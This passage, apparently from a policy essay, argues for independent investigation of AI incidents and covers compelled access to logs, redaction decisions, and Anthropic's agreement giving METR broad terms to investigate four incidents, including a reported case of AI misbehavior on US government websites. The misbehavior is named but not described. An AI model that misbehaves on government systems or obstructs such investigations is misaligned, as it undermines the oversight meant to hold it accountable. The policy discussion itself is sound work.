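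Most of these objections are about how to design the duty. A law that compels access can also compel companies to keep the records, and investigators can read sensitive material in private and publish only their findings. The worry about candour is harder to answer, and may be a reason to keep the investigation separate from any decision about penalties and to leave voluntary arrangements in place for incidents that harm nobody outside the company. When an incident does harm outsiders, the company should not choose the dates, the questions and the redactions.

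For now, companies mostly decide for themselves. The US administration has called on AI companies to report security incidents promptly, according to Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites*. Anthropic could have declined to sign an agreement with METR, but it has given METR broader terms for investigating the four incidents than OpenAI did. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, employees may share confidential information with it, and the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

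A firm and its suppliers can use their contract, without waiting for a law, to name an investigator, give that person access to the log within a few days of a dispute, and require someone other than the firm to decide which passages to black out.
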